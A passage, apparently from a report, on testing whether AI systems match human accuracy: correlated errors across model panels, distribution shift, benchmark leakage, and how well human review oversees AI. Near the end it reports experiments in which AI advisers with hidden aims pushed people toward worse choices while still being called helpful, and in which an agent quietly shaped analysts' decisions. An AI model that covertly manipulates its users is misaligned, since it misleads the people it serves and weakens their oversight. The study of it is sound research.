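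Other panels have had similar problems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges provide 3.5 effective votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product labels provide 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

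A low number of effective votes doesn't make a panel useless. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members. Kohli's panel was only level with its best member on one set of sentences and 6.5 points worse on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. On four-option questions, 15 random guessers would include the right answer about 99% of the time.)

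### Shared errors across language models

The largest study of this kind is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who used the answers of more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
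|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. These shared mistakes weaken the case for using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

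The same study simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejections may have been right, since competent judges would tend to turn down the same weak applicants, but qualified applicants are harmed when every model undervalues them for the same reason.

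Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain how that can happen even when every model is accurate overall. If qualified people of a certain kind make up one in 1,000 cases, a training set of 1,000 random cases has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that set could then reject them, so adding another might not help. With 3,000 cases, the chance falls to about 5%.

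### Correlated forecasts, and what the correlation means

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions that had already resolved. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

Some of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, because the questions had resolved as early as 2019. On 27.1% of the questions, all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%, which Spiro treats as a sign of leakage. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the result, although this filter would miss a leak that reached only one or two of the models.

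The measure itself is a bigger problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people each tossed a coin to choose between forecasting 30% and 70%, for events that happen half the time, their forecasts would be unrelated. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions, measured in the same way.

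The models' shared bias is better evidence. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

### Whether shared difficulty explains the overlap

Judges can also make mistakes on the same cases because those cases are hard. Suppose that 80 of 100 cases are easy and everyone gets them right, and that on the other 20 each judge has an even chance of being right, whatever the others answer. Two judges will then both be wrong on about five cases, and each will be wrong alone on about five more. These counts match the second row of the first table, where κ is 0.44, even though neither judge influenced the other and their only shared weakness is difficulty with the same 20 cases.

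In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to earlier claims that language models agree too much, which is usually called "monoculture." They reanalyzed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. The earlier baselines assumed that a model's chance of being right depended only on its overall ability, but Jo and colleagues also gave each question a difficulty, estimated from how the models had done on it. The excess agreement then shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

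But the new baseline can explain away too much agreement. If every model fails on a question because all of them learned the same false claim, the question looks difficult. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they seemed to find almost no excess agreement, although those models probably share much of their design and training. The excess reappeared as they added other companies' models, because some of the "hard" questions weren't hard for all of those models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a legitimate reason to agree, and on which models and questions are in the data.

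Some of the evidence holds despite the objection. On the Hugging Face questions, models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on those questions, but they can't tell whether there is any on HELM.

Kohli's result also partly holds, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item rather than by how many models failed it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of sentences, and no more than about a third on any set. Human disagreement seems the more useful baseline for a claim of human parity, since the question is whether models share failures that people don't. It is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because people can all give the same wrong answer to a hard question.

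Another approach is to compare agreement between pairs of models with agreement between pairs of people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) did this for choosing the most important sentences in 120 web documents, a task with no right answer. After correcting for sentence position and length, it found that a typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. The gap may partly reflect a difference in task, because the models all received the same instructions while the readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes. The study also measured agreement on choices rather than errors.

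A panel loses the same amount of accuracy whichever explanation of the cause is right. In the example with 20 hard cases, a majority of three judges is wrong on half of them, so its error rate is 10%, the same as one judge's. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cases are hard for everyone, the panel needs better information, such as a biopsy result. If the models share a flaw from their training, a person or a very different system might catch the error.

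### A procedure for comparing errors

1. Give the same cases to the system and to several people, and cross-tabulate the results: both right, only the person wrong, only the system wrong, both wrong. Do the same for each pair of people, because their overlap shows how much difference between judges is normal. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge and an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%, since κ becomes unstable when errors are rare. If real cases are easier than that, report the four counts with intervals, and don't rely on κ. If several systems will check one another, cross-tabulate their errors too, and calculate the majority's error rate directly from their votes.

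2. Ask people who understand the consequences to grade each error as minor, serious or grave, without knowing who made it. Report the number in each grade before adding up any weighted total, and show how the total changes over a reasonable range of weights. Read all the grave errors that only the system made.

3. Calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for each group of people the system will affect, and for important combinations such as older women, for both the system and the human judges. Choose the groups before seeing the results, and give the number of positive and negative cases in each. If a group has too few cases to rule out a serious gap, collect more before claiming parity for that group.

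## Checking whether parity survives a change in the cases

A parity result applies to the cases tested, and the cases a system handles in use are rarely quite the same. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It takes several forms, and a test that detects one can miss another.

Inputs can look different without changing the answer. For example, a tumor is still a tumor when a hospital's new scanner produces grainier images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a covariate shift, in which P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

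The mix can also change while each case remains of a familiar kind. A clinic that used to see mostly routine patients may start to receive difficult referrals. (A changed base rate is another change in the mix.)

In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes. A sudden loss of smell usually meant a cold in 2018, but by the spring of 2020 it often meant Covid-19. Retesting a system on its old cases can't reveal this, because the answer key is out of date too.

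People may also adapt to the system. Spammers reword their messages until they get past a filter, and students learn what scores well with an automated grader. These cases exist only because the system is in use, so no earlier test could have included them.

### How a new mix can turn parity into a deficit

Suppose that a system gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right, while people get 90% and 80% right. The verdict depends on how many of the cases are hard:

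| Share of hard cases | System | People | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 89% | +2.5 points |
| 20% (the test) | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 85% | −7.5 points |

If h is the share of hard cases, the system's lead in points is 5(1 − h) − 20h, or 5 − 25h. The lead is zero only when a fifth of the cases are hard, as in the test. Neither the system nor the people changed between the rows. Someone with the system's and the people's scores for each group could have predicted the deficit, but the overall score of 88% wouldn't have been enough.

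### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The best-known study of a small shift is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They made a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving crowdworkers the original labeling instructions. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The best model fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per picture, and from 96% to 90% with five guesses, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

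Chance couldn't explain the drop, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting was more plausible, since developers had been tuning their models on the original test images for years, but it didn't fit the results either. It should have made the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models were very sensitive to the difference.

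That left open whether people would also find the new images harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five people label 1,000 images from each version, shuffled together. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched anything in the picture.

| | Original test | Rebuilt test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% | −0.6 |
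| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |

On the original images, FixRes matched the average accuracy of the five people tested. On the rebuilt set, it scored five points below their average and also below the least accurate of them. FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap.

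The five people had helped write the paper and had trained for weeks, so their scores show what careful labelers can do rather than what most people would do. Three of them had also reviewed labels for the test images before taking a six-month break. The other two had never seen the images, and their scores also barely fell (by 0.9 and 0.8 points), so memory doesn't explain why people's accuracy fell so little.

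Accuracy also varied by kind of picture, which the overall scores don't show. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was more than 99% accurate on both the original and rebuilt sets, while the best model scored 95% on the original and 89% on the rebuilt one. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds.

Models have since improved. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best had passed 97% on the original images by 2022 under this more lenient scoring, and that nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" were actually correct. Their accuracy was higher than that of four of the five people, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the two versions has closed.

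### People and vision models on new distortions

Testers used to check robustness by adding blur or noise to photographs. Newer vision models learn from billions of web images, many of which are already blurred or noisy, so these distortions are no longer unfamiliar to them. For their LAION-C benchmark, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with geometric shapes.

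Nineteen students each saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and sorted them into 16 categories. The table gives the share they got right, averaged over five levels of distortion:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
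| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The bottom row slightly favors people. Each student saw only two kinds of distortion, so the "best person" score there is an average of the top students' scores in the rows above, while the best model is a single system. That model still leads by 12 points. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 54.1%, about level with the best people.

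Most of the lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best single model averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%, so a benchmark with only those three would have shown parity. A claim that a system is "as robust as people" therefore depends on which changes the testers chose.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models did well on covered pictures partly by using scraps of background that people ignore. The pattern of mistakes fits this. Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4), where 1 means failing on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues take this as a large difference in behavior. But the study collected only one human answer per picture, so it couldn't measure how consistent two people would be with each other. On the hardest pictures in Geirhos and colleagues' earlier study, error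 consistency between two people was only 0.33, so 0.45 isn't obviously low.

Whether a change counts as new also depends on the system's training. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. A developer could do the same and report a high score, but the test would no longer measure how the model handles changes it wasn't trained on.

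### Grading a change by how hard people find it

A setting of 10 on a blur filter and a setting of 10 on a noise filter have nothing in common except the number. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put different distortions on one scale by measuring how much each one lowers people's accuracy:

Δ = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

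The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. Suppose people average 90% on clear pictures, a logit of 2.20, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, then Δ is (0.85 − 2.20)/0.3, or −4.5. If accuracy falls to 50%, Δ is −7.3. Blur and noise with the same Δ are equally hard for people, however different they look.

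Xu and colleagues applied the scale to existing data on 16 categories of object. They used a statistical fit to sort the distortions into four groups. In the "reference" group, people did about as well as on clear pictures. Distortions in the "near" group lowered people's accuracy moderately, and those in the "far" group lowered it severely. In the "extreme" group, people were guessing. The researchers left out this last group when they compared 31 models with people, because guesses can't show whether models and people fail in similar ways.

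The models whose mistakes most resembled people's differed between the near and far groups. Convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, resembled people more than vision transformers did in the near group but less in the far group, where their error consistency with people sometimes fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text did well in both groups. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other.

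These results suggest that a system can fail in familiar ways on slightly degraded images and in strange ways on badly degraded ones. The grades are rough because only four people judged each level of distortion. The scale also misses changes that make the task harder only for machines. The rebuilt ImageNet test would hardly count as a shift on this scale, since people did equally well on both versions, yet the best model lost parity with them on the rebuilt one. Testers therefore need both the grade of the changed cases and the system's accuracy on them.

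### Leaked questions

Language models may already have seen the test questions in training, because public benchmarks circulate online, often with the answers. Suppose a model would get 80% of new questions right, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 84%. If doctors also score 84%, the test will show parity even though the model is four points worse on new questions.

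Evaluators usually guard against leakage by writing new questions. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, extended a public test of medical questions with images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public version and 64.7% on Mercor's, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 83.5% to 62.7%. Leakage could explain the drops, but the new questions may also be harder. Doctors would have to take both versions to separate these explanations.

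Other evidence suggests that leaks don't always matter much. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found no detectable difference in accuracy between published questions and new ones written by experts. But the models got nearly everything right, which left little room for a difference to appear.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test with questions written by six AI models. A search of public question banks found no duplicates or near-duplicates. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6% and the models together scored 94.4%. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08), and the sample was too small to establish parity.

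The design also favored the models in two ways. The same six models had checked the questions and dropped any that fewer than four considered valid, so questions that confused most of them were less likely to remain. And for the 94.4% figure, a question counted as right if at least three of the six models got it right. Individually, the models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the full set of 300 questions, much closer to the physicians.

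### Altered medical questions

Testers can also change questions that a model may have seen. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions. The drops show that the models were fragile. But ruling out every wrong answer is harder than recognizing a right one, and no doctors took the altered test, so we don't know whether their scores would have fallen as much.

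Some changes to the cases can lower accuracy much more than others. In tests of small models, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that rewording questions in lay terms lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average for the open-source models and not at all for GPT-4.1-Nano. Inserting false content lowered it by 6.8 points for the open-source models and 8.0 for GPT-4.1-Nano.

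In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave models seven versions of each question, including one with Roman numerals for labels and one with no answer options. GPT-5-mini scored between 64% and 91% on the individual versions, but got only 58% of questions right in all seven. That last figure can't exceed the score on the hardest version, 64%, so much of the shortfall comes from one hard format rather than from random changes of answer. More worryingly, some models got more than half of the questions right when shown only the four answer options, where guessing would give 25%.

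One set of altered questions does have a human score. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 questions written to prompt a familiar but wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners is unusually drowsy, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model scored 52%.

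The deficit was gone by January 2026, when *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75% on the same questions. That wasn't significantly better than the physicians' 66% (95% interval 55% to 75%). Results about a model's weakness on unfamiliar questions can go out of date within months, and so can the questions once they are public.

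### A sepsis model at a new hospital

A deployed system can perform much worse at a new site than its developer reported. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a widely used model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

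At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged just 183 whom the hospital's doctors hadn't treated promptly with antibiotics.

AUC may have dropped partly because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic also objected that the study hadn't tuned the model to the hospital. In 2022, Epic released a revised version with a new definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

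A later study at Michigan found that the original model did about as well as chance when researchers counted only the predictions made before doctors had recognized the illness. Its scores had apparently drawn on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. If doctors had begun to wait for the alert before ordering those tests, the model would have lost some of that evidence.

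### Whether people notice and ask for help

People do worse on unfamiliar cases too. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 7 of 65 levels of distortion left people's accuracy statistically unchanged. The usual argument for human judgment is that people notice when a case is strange and then ask a colleague or order another test.

That is plausible, but these studies provide little evidence for it. The students in the LAION-C experiment had two seconds to pick a category and couldn't ask anyone. The trap questions come closer to testing it, because 53 of the 100 offered the option of seeking more information. If physicians were much better at knowing when to ask, they should have kept a clear lead on the trap questions, but they had lost it by January 2026. However, an overall score doesn't separate asking at the right time from knowing the answer, and picking an option on a form is easier than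 admitting uncertainty to a senior colleague.

Testers can look for signs that a model may be wrong by asking it the same question many times and checking whether its answers agree. In the 2025 study, the leading models often repeated the same wrong answer, but by 2026 their consistency had become a better guide to whether they were right. It was still unreliable. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%.

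A fairer test would let both people and the system refer cases to someone else. Testers could then check whether each refers more often when the cases become unfamiliar, and whether the referred cases are the ones it would have got wrong. The test should also report the share of cases that each handles alone, because a judge who refers every case avoids mistakes but is no use.

### Testing for a change before and after launch

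Testers should try the system at sites that contributed no training data, and on cases from after its training ended. Later cases are also less likely to have leaked into the training data. One new hospital isn't enough, because results can vary widely between sites, as they did in the October 2026 prostate study.

People should judge the same new cases as the system, because a drop in the system's accuracy could mean that the cases are harder for everyone, in which case the system may still match people. The rebuilt ImageNet test provided evidence against parity only after Shankar and colleagues measured people's accuracy on it.

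Testers should also report results separately for each important stratum, such as the type of scanner or the difficulty of the case, with the number of cases in each. A buyer can then recalculate both scores for the local mix of cases, as in the two-group example. This takes a lot of data, because every stratum for which the developer claims parity needs enough cases for its own non-inferiority test. Recalculating also assumes that accuracy within each stratum stays the same, but concept drift can change it.

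Before anyone acts on the system's verdicts, a hospital or company can run it silently, meaning that it judges live cases but nobody sees its answers until the outcomes are known. A silent run can reveal practical faults that a prepared test set would miss, such as a missing field in the local records. It also gives a fair human score, because the staff judge the same cases without influence from the system.

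A silent run can't show how people will adapt to the system, since they have nothing to adapt to yet. Only monitoring after launch can show that, and it needs to include some cases that people judge without seeing the system's answer. Otherwise, the human score will gradually come to measure how often people agree with the system.

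## Comparing AI alone, people alone and the two together

A silent run, in which staff don't see the system's answers, gives separate scores for the system and the staff. Most hospitals would later show staff the answers. Staff might then do better or worse, and the separate scores can't show which. Deciding about human review therefore requires a test with at least three arms: AI alone, people alone, and people with AI.

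Comparing AI alone with people alone tests for human parity. Comparing people using AI with people alone shows whether the system helps them. Testers have to compare people using AI with AI alone to find out whether human review improves on the system's own verdicts, and many studies leave that comparison out.

It made a large difference in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to 8 points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. From those two arms, GPT-4 seems to be of little use. But GPT-4 on its own scored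 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model could do the task, and the physicians who had it got almost none of the benefit. (The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.)

### When a pair can beat both members

Suppose that a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. Both were right on 75 questions and both were wrong on 5, and the person leaves those answers alone. On the other 20 they disagree, and the person picks the right side 75% of the time:

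| Who is right on the 20 disagreements | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on 10, AI on 10 | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Person on 6, AI on 14 | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| Person on 2, AI on 18 | 77% | 93% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the AI raises the person's score by 13 points, but the AI would score higher alone. To improve on the AI, the person would have to pick the right answer in more than 90% of disagreements in the bottom row, but only in more than half of them in the top row. A pair therefore gains most easily when its members are equally accurate but make different errors, so the fact that an AI matches human accuracy is by itself a poor reason to remove the person.

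Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance gets more attention, but under-reliance accounts for at least three of the person's five bad choices in the bottom row, because the AI is wrong on only two of the disputed questions.

### Two meta-analyses, two years apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

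As in the table, the result depended on who was stronger. The pair beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who do little better than guessing have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

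The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI pair, because the pair has to beat the better of two scores, and that score is probably partly due to luck. This might explain a small part of the −0.23.

The same researchers have now repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to search for new experiments, read them and update the results. The October run covered 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The newer studies barely overlap with the older ones, so they are good confirmation of the average result. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to any particular job.

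Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the two together did better than the AI would have alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are probably well behind today's. As systems improve, more tasks will resemble the bottom row of the table.

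Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, an approach used in only three experiments in the 2024 analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

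### Why AI predictions didn't help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts combine an AI's predictions with their own judgment. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

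The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The radiologists' answers moved toward the predictions, so they hadn't ignored the AI. Their performance improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help the radiologists.

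Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which wastes information but shouldn't make their diagnoses worse than before. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance to 31%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and the radiologist counts it as new evidence, they will multiply the odds by four again and overestimate the chance as 64%.

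Given these mistakes, the best arrangement was to send most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment properly, it would be best to send many more cases to radiologists assisted by the AI. The AI was a 2019 image classifier, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems, but people may well keep counting the same evidence twice when they use newer ones.

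### Conditions under which people and AI do better together

Some recent results are more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made different errors. The researchers combined diagnoses that the doctors and models had made separately, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a model's answer, and the models couldn't influence the doctors' opinions.

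When doctors see the model's answer, its form seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which step-by-step reasoning helped doctors more than a list of possible diagnoses did. This was apparently because the reasoning helped them judge whether the model was right, and the pair's score depends on how well they do that.

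Less skilled people usually have more to gain from working with AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The benefit also depends on the task. In a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

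### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Many professional decisions have no single right answer, so researchers can't measure over-reliance in the usual sense. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial of such decisions, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professionals in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analyzing data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory program.

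The analysis involved four choices between defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) found that analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Analysts chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% when it didn't, so the coin flip that set the agent's side determined roughly 72% of the choices. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

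A separate coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

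Because both options were defensible, the trial shows that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that it led them into error. An analyst with no strong view loses little by following a competent adviser. The trial also had only one task, and the agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. The 72-point effect is too large for these limitations to explain away, but it might be smaller among specialists working in their own field.

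The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 analysts in the trial used the agent, so the comparison with analyses done without AI was not randomized, and the gap is less certain. Still, a company could reasonably want the better code and also want to keep the agent from making the company's choices.

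### What a human signature is worth

The usual argument for human review assumes that the reviewer judges each case independently of the system. Suppose that a system is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer who checks carefully catches 80% of its errors, leaving errors in 2% of cases. If the reviewer instead accepts the system's answer in 60% of cases without really checking, errors remain in 6.8%, even though a person has still signed every case.

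The 86% from Anthropic's trial can't go into this calculation, because it doesn't measure how often experts accept wrong answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that comes closer. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions with one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people who used these advisers still called them helpful. But the participants weren't professionals checking someone's work, and the advisers were trying to mislead them rather than making ordinary mistakes.

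In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, and they completed less. With so few people, the result is only suggestive, but if the pattern holds, an employer who counts finished tasks will reward the people who check the output least.

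People can work with an AI without always following it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, although the test could have missed changes in a few important decisions.

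*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", and that long use of AI erodes the skills that reviewers need. A company that treats review as a safeguard should therefore test it by adding known errors to the reviewers' ordinary work and recording how many they catch. These errors should be about as rare as the system's real ones, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

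Where there is no right answer, a company can check whether reviewers' decisions change with the system's preference, as Anthropic did. Reviewers can also write down their own view before they see the system's, or ask for the best argument on each side. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) wants analysts to be able to explain how a conclusion would change under the alternatives. Claude Code's Plan Mode has users approve the whole plan before the agent starts, which Anthropic says directs oversight to the overall strategy. The important choices are in the strategy, but the agent still proposes the plan first. In 77% of the trial's decisions, the analysts likewise heard the system's view before taking a position.

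### Handing uncertain cases to a person

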